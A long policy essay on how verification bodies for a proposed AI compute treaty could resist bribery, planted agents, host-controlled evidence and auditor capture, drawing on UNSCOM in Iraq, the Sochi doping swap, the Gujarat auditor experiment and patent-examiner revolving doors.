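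Their own proposal is to give inspectors different incentives and keep those incentives secret from the people they inspect. For example, suppose a buyer gains $2 million by cheating but would owe $4 million in penalties if the inspector reported truthfully. The employer detects a false report 10% of the time, and an inspector who gets caught loses only her pay. If all inspectors have the same pay at stake, it must be $20 million each to deter cheating, because the necessary bribe is then 10% of that, or $2 million, which is the buyer's whole gain.

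Now suppose that half the inspectors have $20 million at stake and the other half have nothing, and that the buyer cannot tell them apart. Offering every inspector $2 million would use up his gain. If he offers a token bribe instead, half the inspectors refuse and report him, which costs him $2 million on average and also uses up his gain. Neither offer is profitable, yet the average stake has fallen from $20 million to $10 million. By Ortner and Chassang's formula, the best spread of stakes would reduce the average further, to about $6.1 million.

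Employers are unlikely to pay inspectors this way, and colleagues would resent the unequal pay. Ortner and Chassang suggest varying scrutiny instead. All inspectors could earn the same salary while their employer secretly rechecked some much more often than others. In New York City's Operation Ampscam, for example, police officers posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them. A contractor who had heard of the operation would have to wonder whether the next inspector was a police officer.

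Hidden incentives can also backfire. Inspectors already differ in how much they dislike lying, and a briber cannot see this either. If most of them dislike it enough to refuse the usual bribe, weakening the incentives for some may make more inspectors willing to take a bribe than strengthening them for others would deter. The employer would then do better to give all inspectors the same incentives.

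It may be hard to tell which situation applies, because reported violations could fall either when fewer people cheat or when more bribes succeed. Ortner and Chassang propose comparing inspectors who have different incentives under the same policy. If those who face more scrutiny report more violations, moving slightly more scrutiny to where it has this effect should reduce cheating. This needs a lot of data, which an AI verification body visiting a few dozen sites a year would not have. The body would also have to keep its scrutiny plans secret from foreign intelligence services, which is much harder than hiding them from a contractor.

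### Honesty, fear and states

The basic inequality treats everyone as willing to lie for the right price. Many inspectors would refuse a bribe even if they were sure of getting away with it, and others might help the inspected party for nothing out of loyalty to their country. Threats work differently again. One way to include honesty and threats is to write the condition for refusing as

b + T ≤ p(F + R) + H

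where H is how much the inspector minds betraying her job, in money terms, and T is the harm she expects if she refuses. For someone who wants to help the other side, H is negative. If T is large enough, she gives in even when the bribe is zero.

The extra terms show what the model leaves out, but nobody can put reliable numbers on them. A salary survey can help estimate R, but there is no similar source for how much someone values a brother's safety. Whoever pays a first bribe can also threaten to expose the person who took it, so a second false pass may cost much less than the first.

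Chassang and Padró i Miquel study inspected parties who threaten to retaliate against anyone likely to have reported them. If the authorities act only when an inspector reports a problem, their action reveals who reported it. Ortner and Chassang describe the remedy as limiting how much the authorities' response reveals about the report. For example, a verification body could sometimes order a follow-up visit after a clean report, so that a follow-up would not prove that the inspector had complained. It would have to use some of its visits on sites where nobody had reported a problem.

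A state may also value a false pass for reasons other than profit. At the chip price given with the 2025 draft treaty, 1,000 H100s, enough for a forbidden training run, would cost about $31 million. A $1.5 million bribe, which in the worked example is enough to make accepting it pay even if detection is certain, would add only about 5% to that cost. A government that believed its security depended on the training run could offer far more than any smuggler, and more than any realistic salary could match. If several people had to consent, the government would have to bribe each of them, but it could probably afford to.

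## Inspectors and host staff who answer to a state

A government can bribe, threaten or plant inspectors, and it can call home those who are its own citizens. When foreign inspectors visit its territory, the government often supplies the drivers, interpreters and technicians they depend on. Governments used several of these methods on the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq in the 1990s and on the drug testing at the 2014 Winter Olympics.

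### Iraq's offers to the UN's inspectors

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Economic sanctions would stay in place until Iraq had disarmed, so Saddam Hussein's government had a strong incentive to secure a clean report. Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who led UNSCOM until 1997, later told Reuters that Saddam's deputy Tariq Aziz had offered him a bribe, saying that "a couple of million was there if we report right". Ekéus said he answered that Swedes did not do business that way (Harris, 2005, *Saddam's $2m offer to WMD inspector*).

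The story rests on Ekéus's word, and another published account puts the offer at $1.5 million. Either sum was tiny compared with what Iraq stood to gain. In 1998 Iraq earned $5.11 billion from the oil-for-food programme, which let it sell oil under UN supervision to buy civilian supplies, so $2 million was about three and a half hours' income. The bribe was probably limited by how much Ekéus could have accepted without anyone noticing, rather than by how much Iraq could afford.

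Iraq also tried to recruit less senior inspectors, according to the final report of the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched Iraq for weapons after the 2003 invasion. Saddam's secretary told the group about a presidential decree from the mid-to-late 1990s that ordered the Iraqi Intelligence Service to recruit UNSCOM inspectors, especially Americans. In return, the inspectors would get preferential treatment in business with Iraq after leaving the UN. A promise like this leaves no payment to trace while the inspector is still working. A former officer of the Special Security Organization, which guarded Saddam, said the organization had recruited sources on inspection teams to find out where the teams were going next.

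But Iraq could often learn which site inspectors would visit without help from an insider. In 1991 UNSCOM often gave 24 hours' notice of the site. Iraqi agents later bugged hotel rooms, intercepted inspectors' phone calls and rode in their convoys with radio interception equipment. When the official escort learned the destination, he warned the site in code by walkie-talkie, and an officer there could delay the team until the staff had cleared the building. An investigator who blamed every spoiled surprise visit on a disloyal inspector would often have been wrong.

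Even this much warning did not always give host staff enough time to hide evidence. At Iraq's air force headquarters in July 1998, inspectors found a document listing the chemical munitions used in the war with Iran, although the brigadier in charge had had more than an hour to hide it while they waited at the entrance. Iraqi officials then took the document out of the chief inspector's hands.

### American agents in the camera network

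UNSCOM borrowed much of its staff from member governments. In a 2000 interview with Arms Control Today, *Shifting Priorities*, Ekéus said this was because the Security Council had not wanted a permanent bureaucracy. The borrowed experts accepted the same obligations as other UN field staff, but their own governments paid them and could recall them.

The United States allegedly took advantage of this arrangement. UNSCOM monitored more than 300 sites in Iraq with cameras, and until 1996 inspectors drove out to collect the tapes. In March of that year UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio, through relay stations that American technicians installed and maintained. Gellman (1999), citing US government employees and classified documents, reported in the *Washington Post* that these technicians were intelligence operatives. They had allegedly hidden antennas in the relay stations,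 without UNSCOM's knowledge, to intercept the Iraqi army's microwave communications.

The technicians may have sent UNSCOM accurate pictures throughout. They gave no false pass, but they served an outside interest, and most of what they overheard had nothing to do with banned weapons. One inspector told Gellman that UNSCOM had no interest in the troop rotations of Iraq's V Corps.

American intelligence agencies hid the operation from Ekéus and his Australian successor, Richard Butler. According to Gellman's sources, the CIA told the two men's American deputy, Charles Duelfer, to help keep headquarters staff from interfering. Duelfer did not return Gellman's calls. UNSCOM's director of operations, a US Air Force colonel, clashed repeatedly with the engineer in charge of the relay stations, who told UNSCOM very little about his work. Washington eventually recalled the colonel, but Gellman does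 not give the reason. Still, an officer on loan from a government that controls his next posting is poorly placed to investigate that government's agents.

Ekéus doubted the story. The relay stations stood outdoors under Iraqi control, and he said Iraqi technicians were always taking them apart and would have noticed anything that did not belong. American spokesmen refused to confirm or deny the story.

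The United States did confirm that, in a separate operation, it intercepted the coded radio messages of Iraq's security services at UNSCOM's request. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* reports that Washington gave UNSCOM the parts relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. Sources in the UN Secretary-General's office said this material had helped the United States choose targets for its air strikes in December 1998. RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999) reported that Butler denied his team had spied or helped anyone else spy.

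UNSCOM had already lost access to Iraq weeks before these revelations appeared in the press. Iraq banned inspections in August 1998 and monitoring in October, and the inspectors left just before the December air strikes. According to the Iraq Survey Group, Saddam and his advisers had concluded by August that they would never satisfy UNSCOM and get the sanctions lifted. The revelations made it harder for UNSCOM to return. Iraq's vice-president had called it a "commission of spies" in December, and by March American officials were telling reporters much the same thing. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999, and no inspectors entered Iraq under the new arrangement until late 2002. The dispute over sanctions probably accounts for more of that delay than the spying does.

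Ekéus said in the 2000 interview that routine monitoring had caused few confrontations with Iraq, unlike searches of undeclared sites. If Gellman's sources were right, American agencies hid their antennas in the part of the system that Iraq minded least. Intelligence agencies would be similarly tempted to use monitoring equipment in AI data centres for spying, because it would stay inside a rival's most sensitive buildings for years.

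### The laboratory in Sochi

A host that handles the evidence can corrupt a check without approaching any foreign inspector. Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor, investigated Russian doping for the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which accredits the laboratories that test athletes. McLaren (2016) found in *The independent person report* that the Moscow laboratory protected doped Russian athletes by making their positive results disappear. Russia's sports ministry directed the manipulation, with help from the FSB, the country's security service.

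Staff from the Moscow laboratory also ran the one at the Sochi Games. Sobolevsky, Krotov and colleagues (2014), who worked there, describe a building inside the "strictly secured" Olympic Park with more than 50 Russian specialists and 25 foreign experts, including independent observers. Falsifying a result with so many foreigners present would have been risky, so the Russians replaced the urine instead.

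Each athlete's urine goes into two bottles. The laboratory opens the A bottle for the first test and keeps the B bottle sealed in case the athlete disputes the result. *Sample Swapping*, a summary of McLaren's evidence, describes how the head of sample registration slipped protected athletes' B bottles into his coat pocket while taking the A bottles to be divided up for testing. He then passed the A and B bottles through a "mouse hole" into another room, where the laboratory's director, Grigory Rodchenkov, was waiting with FSB agents. The agents took the B bottles away, removed their caps and replaced the urine. Some of this evidence comes from Rodchenkov, who took part in the swaps and also co-wrote the 2014 paper about the secure building.

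WADA had its own observers at the Games. According to *Andy Parkinson to lead WADA Independent Observer Program at Sochi 2014*, a team of eight would monitor every stage of the testing at random. When WADA (2014) released the observers' findings after the Games, its president, Craig Reedie, called the programme "every bit as robust and professional as we could have hoped for".

The laboratory received 2,134 urine samples during the Olympics, far more than eight people could follow. But extra observers in the testing rooms might not have helped much, because the swap took place out of their sight at a time the Russians chose. Everything afterwards could be genuine, with an honest analyst testing clean urine and reporting that it was clean. To catch the swap, the observers would have had to keep hold of the bottles or find out what was on the other side of the wall.

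WADA later tightened its laboratory standard. The version that took effect in 2021 requires accredited laboratories to be administratively and operationally independent, and bars sports ministries, sports bodies and anti-doping organisations from running them. This removes the ministry from the chain of command but does much less about the FSB, which can pressure people in any laboratory in Russia, whoever runs it.

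Sending the evidence abroad would offer better protection. If the B bottles had gone directly from the athletes to a laboratory in another country, a swap in Sochi would have left the A and B samples different. Similarly, a data centre could send a digital fingerprint of its activity logs out of the country every few minutes. The fingerprint reveals nothing about a log's contents, but it will no longer match the log if anyone edits the log later. Fingerprints would not help if the host's technicians falsified the log before taking them, so inspectors would still have to control the equipment that records the activity.

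### Refusing individual inspectors

A host that fears spies can ask for the right to reject particular inspectors. The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement gives states this right. The agency needs a state's consent before assigning an inspector there. The state can also object at any later time, and the agency must then propose someone else. If repeated refusals hinder inspections, the Director General can refer the matter to the agency's governing board.

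But a state can also use the same right to remove good inspectors. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its consent for several experienced IAEA inspectors. The agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, said they made up about a third of the core group of its most experienced inspectors for Iran. He condemned the decision but acknowledged that the safeguards agreement formally allowed it. The remaining inspectors could see that expertise would not protect them from removal, and may have concluded that it was safer not to be too thorough.

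The right to refuse inspectors is even more useful to a host that studies them. Iraq's security services reportedly kept a database of UN inspectors. A government with such a database and a right of refusal could keep rejecting inspectors it had failed to influence until most of those left were open to its influence.

Limiting refusals would reduce this problem. A treaty could bar states from refusing inspectors once a visit has been announced, and allow each state only a few refusals a year. If an agency had 100 qualified inspectors and a state could reject five, the state would have to choose between rejecting those it most suspected of spying and those who were best at their jobs. However, if only ten inspectors understood AI data centres, rejecting five would remove half of them and badly weaken inspections.

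### Rival states inspecting each other

Another option is to let each side send its own inspectors, without expecting them to be neutral. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2026 analysis for Uppsala University by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, uses this example. It covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In the bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time.

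When inspectors work for their own governments, planted agents are less scandalous because nobody pretends that the inspectors are neutral. The Soviet hosts at Votkinsk could treat every American as a possible spy and plan escorts and routes accordingly. Inspectors are also harder to bribe, since an inspector's government badly wants to know what she finds and has a counterintelligence service to watch her. But her government also decides whether to share her findings. If American inspectors discovered missing chips in China during trade talks, the US government might prefer to keep quiet, and no other country would find out.

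Mutual inspection also depends on the two governments continuing to cooperate. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side up to 18 on-site inspections a year. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never restarted, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. The treaty had no separate inspectorate that could continue without the two governments.

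Brazil and Argentina partly avoid this problem by inspecting each other through a joint agency. Since the early 1990s, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) has sent Brazilian inspectors to Argentine nuclear sites and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones. The inspectors work for ABACC, but each still has a national interest in catching the other country cheating. However, two neighbours on good terms might overlook each other's violations, and outsiders would have no way of knowing. The IAEA therefore also inspects in both countries and draws its own conclusions, which requires a second set of inspectors at many of the same sites.

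Mutual inspection quickly becomes unmanageable as more countries join. Two states need two inspection arrangements, one in each direction, but 20 states would need 380. Andersson Sundén and colleagues give this as a reason why multilateral treaties use institutional inspectors 47.4% of the time, compared with 4.9% for bilateral treaties. These percentages describe what governments agreed to, not how well it worked. Several of the best-known bilateral treaties were also between the United States and the Soviet Union, so the low bilateral figure partly reflects how those two countries dealt with each other.

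### A multinational staff

The Security Council chose a more independent institution after UNSCOM. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* reports that a UN panel recommended employing UN staff as inspectors wherever possible, instead of experts lent by governments. The Council's *UN Resolution 1284* then made the staff of UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, international civil servants under Article 100 of the UN Charter. Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, said its staff took no instructions from governments and that governments were not allowed to give them any, according to UN News' *Blix makes case for return of UN weapons inspectors to Iraq*.

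Inspectors on UN contracts do not depend on their home governments for their salaries, but those governments can still put pressure on them through their citizenship, families and careers at home. The resolution also called for staff "from the broadest possible geographical base", which makes it harder for one country to dominate but gives many more countries a chance to place an agent, who would then have to be found through vetting.

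Inspectors also lose some capability when they are independent of governments. UNSCOM had turned to governments for equipment and expertise it lacked. An agency that refuses borrowed technicians must hire its own, which would be expensive for AI. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of inspectors at the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior machine-learning engineers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspector who could triple her salary by leaving would have little reason to fear dismissal.

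A neutral inspectorate's main advantage is that its findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. But somebody still has to ask for an inspection, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that states have historically not demanded formal challenge inspections of violators backed by a great power. They propose that unusual patterns in computing data should trigger inspections automatically, so no government has to make an accusation. This would help inspectors resist political pressure, although the analysts who set the triggers would become obvious people to bribe or plant.

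### What this means for the United States and China

Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a new international inspectorate for a multilateral AI treaty. The draft by Scher and colleagues is also multilateral, but it explicitly supports independent verification by the United States and China. For sites in those two countries, the record of bilateral treaties favours letting each country send the other inspectors who openly work for the sending government. A Chinese team in a Texas data centre would have a strong incentive to find hidden chips, and the Americans would know that the team worked for China.

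Mutual inspection might be harder to accept for AI chips than it was at Votkinsk, where the Americans mostly had to watch a gate. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuing physical access to the chips, at least at first, which would put them close to trade secrets and military work. The draft's right to reject inspectors would need limits, because the two countries would draw on small pools of experts.

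The host's control over evidence is a bigger weakness. Scher and colleagues propose locating existing chips partly through the member countries' intelligence and law-enforcement agencies. Chinese officials would therefore look for undeclared chips in China, and American officials for those in the United States. If either government were hiding a cluster, its own agencies could steer the search away from it, and the foreign inspectors would spend years guarding only the chips the host had declared. Each side would need its own intelligence and the right to choose inspection sites based on it.

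Inside a declared data centre, each side could install its own recorder on the same cable and compare the results. Neither would have to trust the other's technicians, but each would have to check that the other's recorder did nothing except record. UNSCOM apparently failed to make this kind of check on its relay stations.

Multinational inspectors would be most useful when the two sides disagree. If the Chinese team says that 500 chips are missing and the Americans say that the Chinese miscounted, a multinational team could do a recount. It would need to act quickly and hold the keys to the hall until it finished. The two governments would also have to agree in advance that neither could veto the recount, which the current draft does not require.

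## Who selects, pays and later employs the auditor

An auditor can have a strong reason to lie even if nobody offers her a bribe. When the inspected party chooses the auditor, pays her fee and decides whether to hire her again, she may lose the client if she reports honestly. She may also hope to work for the inspected party one day. These incentives are not crimes in themselves, and they leave no suspicious payment for an investigator to find.

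### What leniency is worth to an auditor

Suppose an audit firm earns a profit of $200,000 a year from inspecting one data-centre company and expects to keep the contract for five more years. Discounted at 5%, that profit is worth about $866,000. If the company would replace the firm after a bad report, the $866,000 works like the bribe b in the earlier inequality. With a 10% chance of getting caught, the firm would have to face a loss of roughly $8 million for honest reporting to be more profitable.

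The auditor can also help her client without writing down a false number. She can let the client suggest which hall to visit, accept a price quotation as proof of a lease, or describe 200 missing servers as "awaiting delivery". The two of them never have to discuss any of this. If her firm becomes known as lenient, companies with something to hide will hire it.

Credit ratings offer some evidence that this happens. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. According to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), the gap between the ratings was wider when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. In their own study, Duflo and colleagues changed who chose and paid the auditors and measured what happened.

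### The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to hire a private environmental auditor every year since 1996. The auditor visits three times, samples the plant's air and water, and sends a report to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The board also recertified audit teams every two years, limited how long a firm could audit the same plant, and could decertify auditors who filed false reports.

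In practice, plants shopped around for cheap, favorable audits. They reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480), although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. Duflo and colleagues inferred that auditors often skipped some measurements and made up the results. The board trusted the reports so little that it mostly reviewed them as a formality.

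The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. In the control group, 240 plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers and the board changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
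- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks on 20% of the auditors' readings. A back-check is a second, independent inspection made to test the first, and half of them took place within ten days of the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

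Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent back-checkers to control plants without warning the auditors there. The results were especially bad for soot and dust from boilers. Auditors had reported that 93% of the control plants met the legal limit, but 59% of the back-check readings were above it. Auditors put 73% of their readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a plant complies without its reading looking suspiciously low, but only 19% of the back-check readings fell in that range.

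Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported compliance in about 29% of readings at control plants. The reforms cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked for both groups at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad firms with good ones. A verification body would have had trouble classifying these firms as honest or dishonest, because their reporting depended on the rules they worked under.

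Plants in the treatment group also polluted less, with average emissions 0.21 standard deviations below the control group's about six months after the last audits. A few extremely dirty control plants account for part of that gap, and capping the top 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

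Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, probably because an honest report was most likely to get them punished. When the board's own inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit, more than 70% of its responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off the plant's power. For pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, below 10% were.

### Why no single change gets the credit

Every plant in the treatment group got the same package of changes, so the experiment shows only their combined effect. There were too few plants to test each change separately. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on each other. An auditor with a higher fee but no back-checks could keep the extra money and go on inventing numbers. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would win business even with some back-checks. Random assignment would not help much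 if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements.

The timing suggests that the accuracy bonuses helped. Pollution readings in the treatment group jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the control group and the earlier trend, just when the bonuses began. But the bonuses began at all the treatment plants at the same time, so something else that changed between the two years might explain the jump. In the control group, audit firms reported more accurately after a recent back-check at one of their plants, perhaps because they realised that it could happen again. The researchers call this evidence tentative.

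A government that copied only the random assignment would therefore have no good reason to expect an 80% improvement. The full package cost an estimated $1,300 per plant, including some of what plants spent on cleaning up. Duflo and colleagues put the benefits at about $7,300 per plant, but say that both figures depend on strong assumptions.

### Applying the results to server inspections

A similar system for AI servers might charge the seller an inspection fee on every large order and put the money in a central pool. A body with no stake in the sale would choose the inspector at random and send a different one to recheck some of the sites. Sales staff would no longer choose the auditor, and a manager could not arrange a "friendly" one, as prosecutors allege happened in the New York case. The cost need not be a serious obstacle, since a $10,000 inspection would add less than 2% to the price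 of a single $550,000 server.

Back-checks should give clearer results for servers than for pollution. A plant's emissions vary from day to day, so two honest readings can differ, but a server with a given serial number is either in the rack or not. But ten days is long enough to truck servers in or out. The back-checker would also have to switch the machines on, because rereading the labels would not expose dummies like those in the New York case.

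Random assignment may be less useful when there are few inspectors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. If only three firms were qualified to inspect AI data centres, a chip buyer could befriend all three.

The money at stake is also much larger with AI servers. The plants in the experiment each had less than about $2 million of capital investment, while the smugglers in the Taiwan case reportedly made about $287,000 per server. A company that cannot choose its inspector can still try to bribe the one assigned, and it could offer far more than a textile plant could. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that auditors might also begin to collude with the back-checkers over a longer period than the experiment's two years.

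The system also needs penalties to work. If a seller kept supplying a buyer after learning that the buyer's servers were missing, the buyer would have little reason to care who had chosen the inspector.

### Patent examiners and the firms that hire them

Paying inspectors from a central pool does nothing to stop them from favoring companies they may hope to work for later. Some of the best evidence on this "revolving door" comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office, whose examiners decide which inventions get patents. Many examiners leave to join the law firms that file the applications.

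Tabakovic and Wollmann (*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, 2018) linked more than a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and the firms that later hired those examiners. The patent office assigns applications roughly at random within each technical specialty, so an examiner cannot easily choose a favourite firm's strong applications. Supervisors must review junior examiners' decisions, but they mostly just approve them.

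Patent examiners who moved to a law firm had granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to that firm than to others. Two other findings suggest that the prospect of a job, and not just admiration for the firm's work, influenced them. Grant rates were also 6.2% to 11% higher for other firms in the same ZIP code (postal area) as the eventual employer, which could have hired the examiners but did not. The favouritism was also stronger in years when firms were hiring more. The patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that the examiners had lowered their standards.

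Tabakovic and Wollmann emphasise that an unspoken understanding, or even a social norm, would produce the same pattern as an explicit deal. An examiner may not want to annoy people she hopes to work with. Each decision can look reasonable, and the bias appears only across a very large number of them, probably far more than an AI verification body would make.

The temptation could be greater in AI. After two years, a patent examiner earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a patent attorney can start at $160,000. The pay gap between international weapons inspectors and senior machine-learning engineers is much wider. Suppose that going easy on a company raised an inspector's chance of a job there by 15 percentage points, and that the job paid $400,000 a year more for three years. Ignoring discounting, her expected gain from leniency would be $180,000. That is more than the $150,000 bribe at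 which the inspector in the earlier example became corruptible, and this inspector would run almost no risk of prison.

But some employers prefer tough inspectors. Tabakovic and Wollmann cite a study of lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator. It found that law firms defending companies against the SEC hired its harsher prosecutors. Earlier studies of bank examiners also mostly did not find that regulators served the banks. Credit analysts did give higher ratings to companies they later joined, but only by about a tenth of a standard deviation. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) argues that whether the revolving door is desirable can depend on the agency.

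Whether a chip company hires strict or lenient inspectors from an AI verification body may depend on who does the hiring. The company's compliance team might want the inspector who found the most missing servers, while its sales department might want the one who found the fewest.

### Cooling-off periods and scarce experts

During a cooling-off period, people who have left a verification body may not work for those they inspected. Under a 2004 US law, a bank's senior examiner may not take paid work with that bank for a year after leaving the regulator.

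Making an inspector wait a year before she changes jobs only slightly reduces what she gains from the move. Suppose she could move to a company that would pay her $400,000 a year more for the next ten years. Discounted at 5%, the extra pay is worth about $3.1 million. If she has to wait a year and still stops working at the same date, it is worth about $2.7 million, or 12% less. The wait probably helps more by making a private promise of a job unreliable, because the manager who made it may have left by then or the company may have stopped hiring.

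Iraq planned to reward UN inspectors with later business deals, so a ban on such rewards for AI inspectors would need to cover consulting and contracts as well as salaried jobs.

The main argument against such bans is that talented people may refuse a government job if it blocks the private job they are best suited to. The prospect of that private job may also make examiners work harder, even if it biases them. Tabakovic and Wollmann say that their results alone do not justify restricting where officials work next.

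This objection is stronger in AI than in banking because AI evaluators and laboratories hire from each other. A researcher who expects to move between the two every few years might not join an evaluator whose rules would keep her out of every major laboratory for a year after she left. The evaluator would then have to hire people who understood the models less well, and laboratories could fool them more easily.

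For chip inspections, a verification body could set different rules on later employment for different jobs. Someone who checks serial numbers and seals needs careful training but not a background in AI research, so a strict ban would probably deter few good candidates. The analysts who look for a hidden training run in a data centre's logs are much harder to replace. The body could let them leave freely for companies they had never inspected, and pay their salaries during a one-year wait before they joined a company they had inspected. Even at the top weapons inspectors' salary of about $130,000, this would be a small expense compared with the harm of losing them or having them go easy on a future employer.

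### Independence rules in AI audit laws

Recent AI audit schemes mainly concern developers' safety practices, not counts of compute. An auditor could follow all their rules without inspecting any chips. The schemes' rules on auditor independence still matter here because lawmakers may copy them if they ever require compute audits.

Illinois passed the strictest of these laws, SB 315, in July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as the only state that requires an independent audit of large AI developers. From 2028, the requirement will apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. The auditor checks whether the company has adequate internal controls and has done what the law requires, such as publishing and following a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

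This law uses compute only to decide which companies it covers. A company that understated the size of its training runs could stay below the limit, and no auditor would check.

The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates final passage, bars the developer and the auditor from holding a financial interest in each other. The developer may pay the auditor but may not make the payment depend on the results, and the auditor's report must disclose conflicts of interest. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the same rules in the signed law.

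These rules prevent a bonus for a favourable report but not the loss of next year's contract after an unfavourable one. The audit provisions also let the developer choose the auditor, and include no cooling-off period. On selection and payment, Illinois is much closer to Gujarat's old system than to the experiment:

| | Gujarat's usual system | Gujarat experiment | Illinois law |
|---|---|---|---|
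| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random | The developer |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool | The developer |
| Fee | Negotiated | Fixed, then linked to accuracy | Negotiated, but not linked to results |
| Back-checks | Very little oversight | 20% of readings | No requirement |
| What the regulator receives | The report | The report | A redacted report |

The redactions could make a weak audit hard to spot. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the law gives no state body an explicit right to an unredacted copy. The developer may also stop the auditor from taking notes or removing documents, ostensibly to protect trade secrets and security. Both are worth protecting, but the auditor would have few records of what she had seen if somebody later accused her of ignoring a problem.

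The penalties are small for companies of this size. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, and $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that must be audited. In Gujarat, plants cut pollution mainly when they risked being shut down.

Latham & Watkins expects the requirements for expertise and independence to shrink the pool of qualified auditors significantly in the short term. Financial auditors may not understand AI safety, and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence. Adding a cooling-off period now might leave developers with almost nobody to hire. Changing who pays the auditors would be easier, because Illinois will already charge large developers fees to cover the cost of administering the law. It could collect the auditors' fees the same way and assign the auditors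 itself.

California has concentrated on approving auditors. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. Under SB 813, the state would set up a process for qualifying and designating independent organisations that assess AI systems, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

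A registry can exclude people who are incompetent or have an obvious conflict of interest. It may do little about auditors who compete to please their clients, since the auditors who filed false reports in Gujarat had government certificates. If developers can choose anyone on California's list, they will still have a reason to look for the most lenient auditor on it.

### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

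Six companies, including Nvidia, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is not legally enforceable. If each company chooses its own auditor, the auditor will depend on the client's goodwill, as Gujarat's auditors did, and nobody will be able to sue a company for replacing an auditor who was too strict.

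Anthropic and OpenAI have also pledged to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the commitment in an essay on 12 September 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it. An evaluator who spends months at a company can learn far more than an auditor who visits once a year. But she also mixes daily with the people she is assessing, may come to share their view of the risks, and is well placed to apply for a job there.

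Some researchers cited by Duflo and colleagues argue that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat results suggest that better incentives can overcome at least some of this bias. But the auditors there spent only about a day at each plant in each of three seasons, so they had little time to befriend plant staff.

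## Vetting staff before and after hiring

Random assignment and fixed fees do little against someone who joined a verification body to spy on it. The usual defence is vetting, in which an employer tries to find out whether an applicant is who she claims to be and whether debts or unexplained income suggest that someone could bribe her, or already has. The employer also looks for relatives or associates through whom a foreign government could pressure her, and for lies, thefts or security breaches in earlier jobs.

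Because very few employees are disloyal, even a fairly accurate check will usually flag far more honest people than spies.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The US National Research Council, in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), worked through an example while reviewing the use of polygraphs to screen staff at the Department of Energy's nuclear laboratories. A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily reactions while someone answers questions, and an examiner judges from these whether she is lying. The council imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a test more accurate than the research gave any reason to expect. The agency can set the test to be sensitive, so that it catches most spies, or strict, so that it rarely accuses loyal staff:

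| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Share of those failing who are spies | 0.5% | 4.9% |

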